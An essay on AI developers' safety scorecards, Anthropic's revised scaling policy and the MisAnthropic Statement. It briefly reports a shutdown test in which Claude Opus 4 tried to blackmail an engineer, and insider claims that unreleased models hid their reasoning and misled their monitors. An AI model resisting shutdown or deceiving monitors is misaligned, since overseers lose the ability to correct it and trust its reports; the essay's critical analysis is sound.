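Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than vague ones ("we may consider").

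Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest with 8. The median was 18.

Those scores are low, but the criteria describe practices in industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. A fairer comparison may be with what AI companies have already shown to be possible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted for each criterion. This is an unusually concrete estimate of the best-conduct baseline, at least for written policy, because at least one company had already accepted each provision. Anthropic's framework scored 20 points lower than one it could have assembled from its own and its rivals' documents.

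The frameworks were weakest in three areas. Almost none described how to look for kinds of danger nobody had thought of yet. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Their plans for a loss of control over AI were often research directions rather than safeguards.

Independent oversight was rare too. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive mainly responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. These omissions are harder to excuse than gaps in the science, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and auditors.

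A company could score well for a framework that it doesn't follow or that sets thresholds far too high. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Grok 4 also exceeded the threshold for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework, and xAI removed the draft's specific thresholds from the final version a month after releasing the model. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third, though the researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

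The Foundation Model Transparency Index more narrowly measures whether companies disclose 100 specific things, such as where they got their training data, how much energy they used, and whether they protect whistleblowers. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

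Part of the fall is due to a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent. Anthropic was among those that stopped preparing their own, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

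IBM's score of 95 measures transparency, which is different from safety. A company could earn most of the points by describing its data, chips and customers in detail, even if it did little to make its model safe.

### What the scores leave out

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though the company dropped its promise to pause between those dates. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade may still be justified. The new policy was detailed and provided for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and some reviewers may have thought this mattered more than the promise. The panel had also gained a member. But a reader who looked only at the grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

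The scorecards mostly measure what companies publish. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. As with the scores for the White House commitments, a low grade may reflect secrecy rather than carelessness. An open company therefore scores better both in the domain for sharing information and wherever reviewers find something to credit in its documents.

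This makes comparisons with Chinese companies difficult, because they rely more on government rules and make fewer voluntary promises. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law. The reviewers still criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most extreme risks to the government.

Lobbying counts for very little, because only one of the 37 indicators covers a company's conduct on AI safety laws. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in its domain equally, that one would make up about 1.7 percent of the overall score. Reviewers were free to give it more weight, and they did criticise OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for its connection to Leading the Future. But a company's excellent testing programme could still easily outweigh its successful campaign against a law that would have required every developer to test its models.

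None of the three scorecards estimates a company's net effect on the world. They don't deduct points for speeding up the AI race or award points for persuading a rival to slow down. They also don't adjust for how dangerous a company's models are. Mistral's models may pose much less risk than Anthropic's because they are less capable, even if Mistral takes less care. A high score is evidence that a company takes care, but it can't show that the world is better off with the company than without it.

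Reviewers' judgement matters a great deal when they choose the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all relaxed earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts, but the panel explicitly weighed this only in Anthropic's case. It mentioned a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei had said in June that he didn't know how the military had used Claude, and that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed about this or how much it lowered Anthropic's grade.

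The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral either. In early December, its website still featured the summer edition alongside the institute's campaigns. Companies score higher on one indicator for endorsing the institute's Statement on Superintelligence and on another for answering its survey. If all indicators had equal weight, those two together would count for twice as much as everything a company does about safety laws.

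Axios pointed out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which supported Musk in court against OpenAI and which OpenAI later subpoenaed. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but OpenAI could reasonably object to Revanur. There is no sign that she favoured Musk, whose company fell from fourth place to seventh.

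Combining several scorecards does less to cancel out such biases when the scorecards share sources. Anthropic leads both the Index and SaferAI's study, but the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence. Anthropic's two first places are therefore weaker evidence than two fully independent results would be. The institute also drew on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Stein-Perlman ran, for its list of published safety research.

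The scorecards sometimes disagree. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to what each scorecard measures. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered things like published research. The broader measure is probably better for predicting how a company will behave, but the narrower one is easier to check.

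### Whether grades change what companies do

Mistral made the clearest objection to the Index. It told Axios that the method penalises open models, which customers can adapt with whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is close to impossible once anyone can download the model. But openness doesn't stop a company from publishing a whistleblowing policy or answering a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral had also promised to publish a safety framework at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and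 the Index found that it still hadn't. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

Tegmark defends the Index partly by pointing to its effect on companies. He told Axios that it was already influencing their internal discussions, and that more than half of them had answered the survey after showing little interest at first. In December, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. That was five out of eight companies, and in July it was five out of nine, so participation had stopped growing. Tegmark's claim about internal discussions is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

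The Transparency Index provides better evidence. For its 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. The researchers also saw some companies set up internal processes for answering. The companies probably wouldn't all have published the same facts that spring if nobody had asked.

This effect seems to be limited and may not last. In the 2025 edition, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid ranking particularly low but have little reason to aim high. If they are right, a ranking can bring the worst of the big companies closer to the others, but it won't raise the group as a whole much.

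Even the pressure to avoid last place works only on companies that care about their ranking. xAI had answered the institute's earlier surveys but ignored this one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Not answering may itself have lowered the score, since answering earns credit and gives reviewers more to assess. But a company that expects a bad grade either way might prefer to skip the survey and call the grading unfair.

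The law can also discourage companies from making the specific promises that scorecards reward. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. SaferAI gives more credit for specific promises, but a prosecutor can also more easily prove that a company broke one. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to write "we may consider pausing" and accept the lower score. If the law required certain promises, a company could no longer protect itself by promising less.

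## Judging a developer by its rivals, by its own ideals or by a fixed bar

Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's index with a C+. Its rank compares it with other developers, while its grade compares it with what the reviewers thought a developer should do. Someone who hears only the rank will therefore think better of the company than someone who hears only the grade.

People can compare a developer with its rivals, with its own stated ideals, or with a fixed bar, meaning what the situation requires whatever anyone else does or has promised. Mowshowitz wrote of Anthropic that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

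Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the change shows how the three standards can lead to different verdicts. The new policy compares well with rivals' policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their own caution depend on what others did, and the index's reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade. The policy falls short of Anthropic's own ideals, because the company had promised in 2023 to pause if it couldn't keep its models safe. It also fails a fixed bar, because a model that is too dangerous to build without certain protections is no safer when a rival is building one too.

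The rewrite also changed the standard Anthropic sets itself. The old promise to pause was a fixed bar. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to consider delaying if it is in the lead and thinks that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. If its competitors became less careful, Anthropic could do the same and still keep its promise to match them.

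### What rivals do

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Days earlier, xAI's chatbot had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. He admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested their models beforehand and documented what they found. Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though it hadn't published the results.

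Marks was judging xAI by its rivals. His criticism was hard to dismiss because he was asking xAI only to do what three other companies were already doing, which didn't require solving a scientific problem. But the rivals didn't set a very high standard. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model.

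xAI published a report on Grok 4 in August 2025 and released similar ones for several later models. The critics may deserve some credit for this, but so may the EU's code of practice, since xAI signed its safety chapter that summer. In other respects xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has fallen further behind. Its index score has dropped to an F, partly because of the sexual images that people made with Grok. Grok's owner has itself warned investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry heightened risks. So xAI has mostly caught up on publishing reports, which was probably the easiest thing to copy.

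Comparing developers with their rivals is most useful to people who have to choose one. The blogger awestover, in *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, advises people who improve AI capabilities to work at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as second choice. The post argues that both have safety teams and a better safety culture, and have made sacrifices to show that they care. It is less fair to OpenAI, which does employ safety researchers. But the advice is only for people who can't be persuaded to work on safety or leave AI altogether. Someone willing to do either needs to know whether the best developer is good enough to work for, and can't learn that from a ranking. The same is true of a business that could manage without AI and needs to know whether the best supplier is good enough to buy from.

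In 1932, an American judge explained the problem with relying on such comparisons. Two tugs, one of them called the *T. J. Hooper*, had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them back to port. Hardly any tug company supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Courts still treat industry practice as evidence in such cases, since it often shows what is feasible, but they don't treat it as conclusive. If every AI developer is reckless, the least reckless one will compare well with its rivals despite being reckless itself.

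### What the company says it stands for

Delaware law gives public benefit corporations a way to judge themselves by their own ideals. At least every two years, the directors must tell shareholders what goals they have set for the public benefit, how they measure progress, and how the company has done. The directors choose the goals and measures, and nobody outside the company has to check the result unless the company's own rules require it.

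One goal in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report for 2026 is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence shows how far off that goal is. But Anthropic can't reach it alone, so failing to reach it wouldn't prove much about the company's conduct. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes a more testable statement, that Anthropic was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The company did well by that standard when it held back its Mythos-class models and badly when it dropped its promise to pause.

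Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that a company that claims to be more responsible than others invites a higher standard. This seems fair, because the claim brings benefits. It helps Anthropic recruit people who wouldn't work for a company they thought was careless, and it makes lawmakers more willing to listen. Similarly, a restaurant that advertises itself as nut-free owes its customers more care with nuts than other restaurants do.

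Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in an essay on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that people who take it upon themselves to build superintelligence have a duty to put even more effort into changing the circumstances. He also argued that Anthropic falls short of its leaders' stated beliefs. In an interview with Exame, he said the United States and China should supervise the most advanced chips so that no company or country could go ahead alone. He compared the race to a bus heading for a cliff and said the passengers should brake before discussing the exact chance of going over.

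Anthropic can't easily dismiss this, because its own defence depends on the circumstances. It says it develops AI because our civilisation won't do so as cautiously as a wiser one would. By that reasoning, anything that made civilisation a little wiser would be extremely valuable.

Poor odds of success aren't much of an excuse either. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 1 in 4. If a campaign for an international agreement had only a 1 in 50 chance of success, and success would halve the danger, the campaign would still reduce the danger by a quarter of a percentage point. That is a large benefit from something a company of Anthropic's size could easily pay for.

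Anthropic has made some effort. In June 2026, Futurism reported, it wrote that the world would be better off with the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. That is a much weaker position than calling for a global pause, which is how Futurism described it. In September Amodei proposed slowing down, and in November he proposed binding rules, though a weaker draft bill from his company came to light between the two proposals.

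Amodei could answer that he is acting on his own beliefs, which differ from Soares's. He thinks careful work can make the danger very small and that a pause might let authoritarian states build AI first. Someone who believes both has good reasons not to campaign for a halt. But those beliefs don't explain why Anthropic, in the draft bill, asked Congress for less than what it had called the minimum in June. Soares therefore has a stronger case that Anthropic hasn't pushed hard enough for the rules it says it wants than that it is wrong not to seek a halt.

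### Two kinds of hypocrisy

Critics often call Anthropic hypocritical. They may mean that it pretends to hold a belief, or that it sincerely holds the belief but fails to live up to it.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's founders were sincere. In NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), the journalist Kevin Roose read from notes he made in 2023, when Anthropic had about 150 people in a cramped office. He had written that there was "nothing fake or cynical" about their worry and that he had never covered a more worried company. An employee on the business side told him they needed to make money so that the researchers could "save the world". Roose was so struck by the company's priorities that he couldn't see why anyone would invest. Notes written before Anthropic was rich are better evidence of its founders' sincerity than anything it says now, though they can't show what thousands of later employees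 believe.

The other kind of hypocrisy is harder to rule out. Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but thought their worry made the company's mission hypocritical. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, wanted Anthropic to change what it told governments. Albergotti reported that Miles thought the company could present itself as a good one for the job while admitting it would prefer that nobody, itself included, work towards superintelligence. That would make Anthropic's public position match what many of its staff believe, though it wouldn't remove the danger.

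People also draw opposite conclusions from the hypocrisy. Soares wants Anthropic to act on its warnings, while Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, wants the government to stop listening to them. Wilcox mentions the weakened safety commitments, a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books used to train Claude, and a simulated shutdown test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs. He concludes that such a company "has no business lecturing America" about responsible AI.

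The blackmail test is strange evidence against Anthropic's honesty, since Anthropic itself published the result. Wilcox's conclusion also doesn't follow. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer, and if Claude might blackmail people, that is a reason to regulate it. A company's hypocrisy is a good reason to doubt its promises but a poor reason to doubt its warnings, particularly when people outside the company give the same ones.

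### Companies that promise nothing

Judging developers by their own ideals could reward those that have none. Suppose we could score a developer's care from 0 to 100, and that any score below 50 is unacceptable.

| | Care it promises | Care it takes | Compared with its promise | Compared with its promise or 50, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 60 | 30 short | 30 short |
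| Company B | 10 | 15 | 5 above | 35 short |

If we judge companies only by their promises, the careless company B passes and the much more careful company A fails. To correct this, in the last column every company must also meet a minimum standard, so a promise can raise what we expect of a company but never lower it.

This doesn't remove the unfairness completely. A third company that promised 50 and took that much care would pass, while company A would still fail despite taking more. But unlike the third company, A let people rely on care it didn't take. An engineer, for example, may have turned down a better-paid job to work there. A could stop misleading people by admitting that it operates at 60, though it might then lose recruits, and its staff would have less to hold its leaders to. It makes more sense to criticise A for falling short of its promise and still give it credit for being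 the most careful of the three.

Ignorance wouldn't excuse B either. The law usually judges someone who knowingly runs a risk more harshly than someone who should have noticed it and didn't, but both can be at fault. A frontier developer entirely unaware of the risk would have had to miss a decade of warnings from its own industry.

Most developers have professed some ideals. In 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on large AI experiments, and he launched xAI the same year. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise would be awkward to apply now, since Anthropic can claim to be such a project.

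Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, among those who signed the call to ban superintelligence. It also counts six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none of those companies' leaders and nobody from Meta or xAI. Zhang has therefore publicly accepted a stricter ideal than Amodei or Altman has, but his company still got an F for existential safety the following summer. His signature makes it easier to accuse him of falling short, and it would be a pity if that discouraged other chief executives from signing.

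### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, a group of its critics published a three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be first to build recursively self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI and that it could put too much power in a few hands. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

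It isn't clear who wrote the statement. Exame notes that it names no author. Mint reported that the Center for AI Safety had published it, but the centre says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" the coalition. Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained and defended the statement to the press.

The National counted at least 80 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Soares and Max Tegmark, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, signed alongside the entrepreneurs George Hotz and Guillaume Verdon, who want AI to develop faster.

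Some signatories have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which Hendrycks has advised, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on the open models that compete with Claude. Mary Rasenberger is from the Authors Guild, which has fought AI companies over their use of books. These interests are a reason to check the accusations carefully. But Hart and Scholze have no obvious stake in any AI company, and anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's safety policy for themselves.

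Other critics of Anthropic declined to sign. Exame reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, told Gizmodo the text was too strong. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but didn't want to damage their relationships or funding. That fits the earlier worry that money may keep critics silent, though Hendrycks had an interest in making support for the statement look larger than the list of names.

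Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei had written that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size almost every day, and he called "strong antibodies against corporate power" healthy. This is a gracious attitude to criticism, but it doesn't answer any particular accusation. His November account of the race to the top came closer to answering the charge of racing.

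### Unsafe, or worse than the others

The signatories write in their introduction to the statement that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, and that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They distinguish Anthropic from its rivals by how it presents itself, and don't claim that it is less safe. Someone could sign the statement and still think that OpenAI, xAI and Meta are all more dangerous.

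The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" without saying what a safe company would do, so they give no fixed bar to judge it by. They would probably struggle to agree on one, since Soares thinks nobody should be building superintelligence and Verdon wants companies to build AI faster. Hendrycks himself says the coalition disagrees about almost everything except the contradiction between what Anthropic says about safety and what it does. The long list of signatories therefore supports the charge of hypocrisy much better than the charge that Anthropic is unsafe.

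The charge of hypocrisy is mostly fair but somewhat exaggerated. In its share filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next, and presented this as a competitive advantage. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but "in private" go as fast as they can. The filing is public, though, so investors could read about the danger and the advantage in the same document. "Quietly" is also a bad description of the February policy rewrite, which Kaplan explained in an interview with Time, though it better fits some earlier edits.

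The charge about regulation is fair when applied to the draft bill but not to Anthropic's whole record. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, and it endorsed that law when other developers didn't. The accusation that Anthropic is trying to "amass power" is harder to assess. Anthropic has acquired a lot of power, with a listing that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, but any company whose product sold that well would have too.

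Some of the better evidence that Anthropic is unsafe came out after the statement, and it also applies to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* describes an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources. Staff at the two companies said that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The sources are anonymous, but if they are right, both companies fail the very modest fixed bar of being able to control their own models.

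The distinction between "unsafe" and "worse" matters to investors too. Tegmark urged them to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares. An investor who avoids AI altogether is acting on the claim that Anthropic is unsafe, but one who buys a rival's shares instead is assuming that the rival is better, which the signatories never said.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, one hostile reply, argues that the signatories want power themselves. It cites MIRI's proposal for an international agreement that would monitor AI chips and restrict some research. Such a treaty would give officials a great deal of power, and its supporters should explain who would restrain those officials. But the reply treats the signatories as one faction that wants to shut AI down, which Verdon and Hotz clearly don't, and it doesn't show that Anthropic is safe.

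How high a fixed bar should be depends mainly on how hard it is to control very capable AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods. In that case, the company mainly needs to operate better, by securing its tests and keeping its promises. If the problem is much harder, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone", and no developer could meet the bar just by being more careful than the others.
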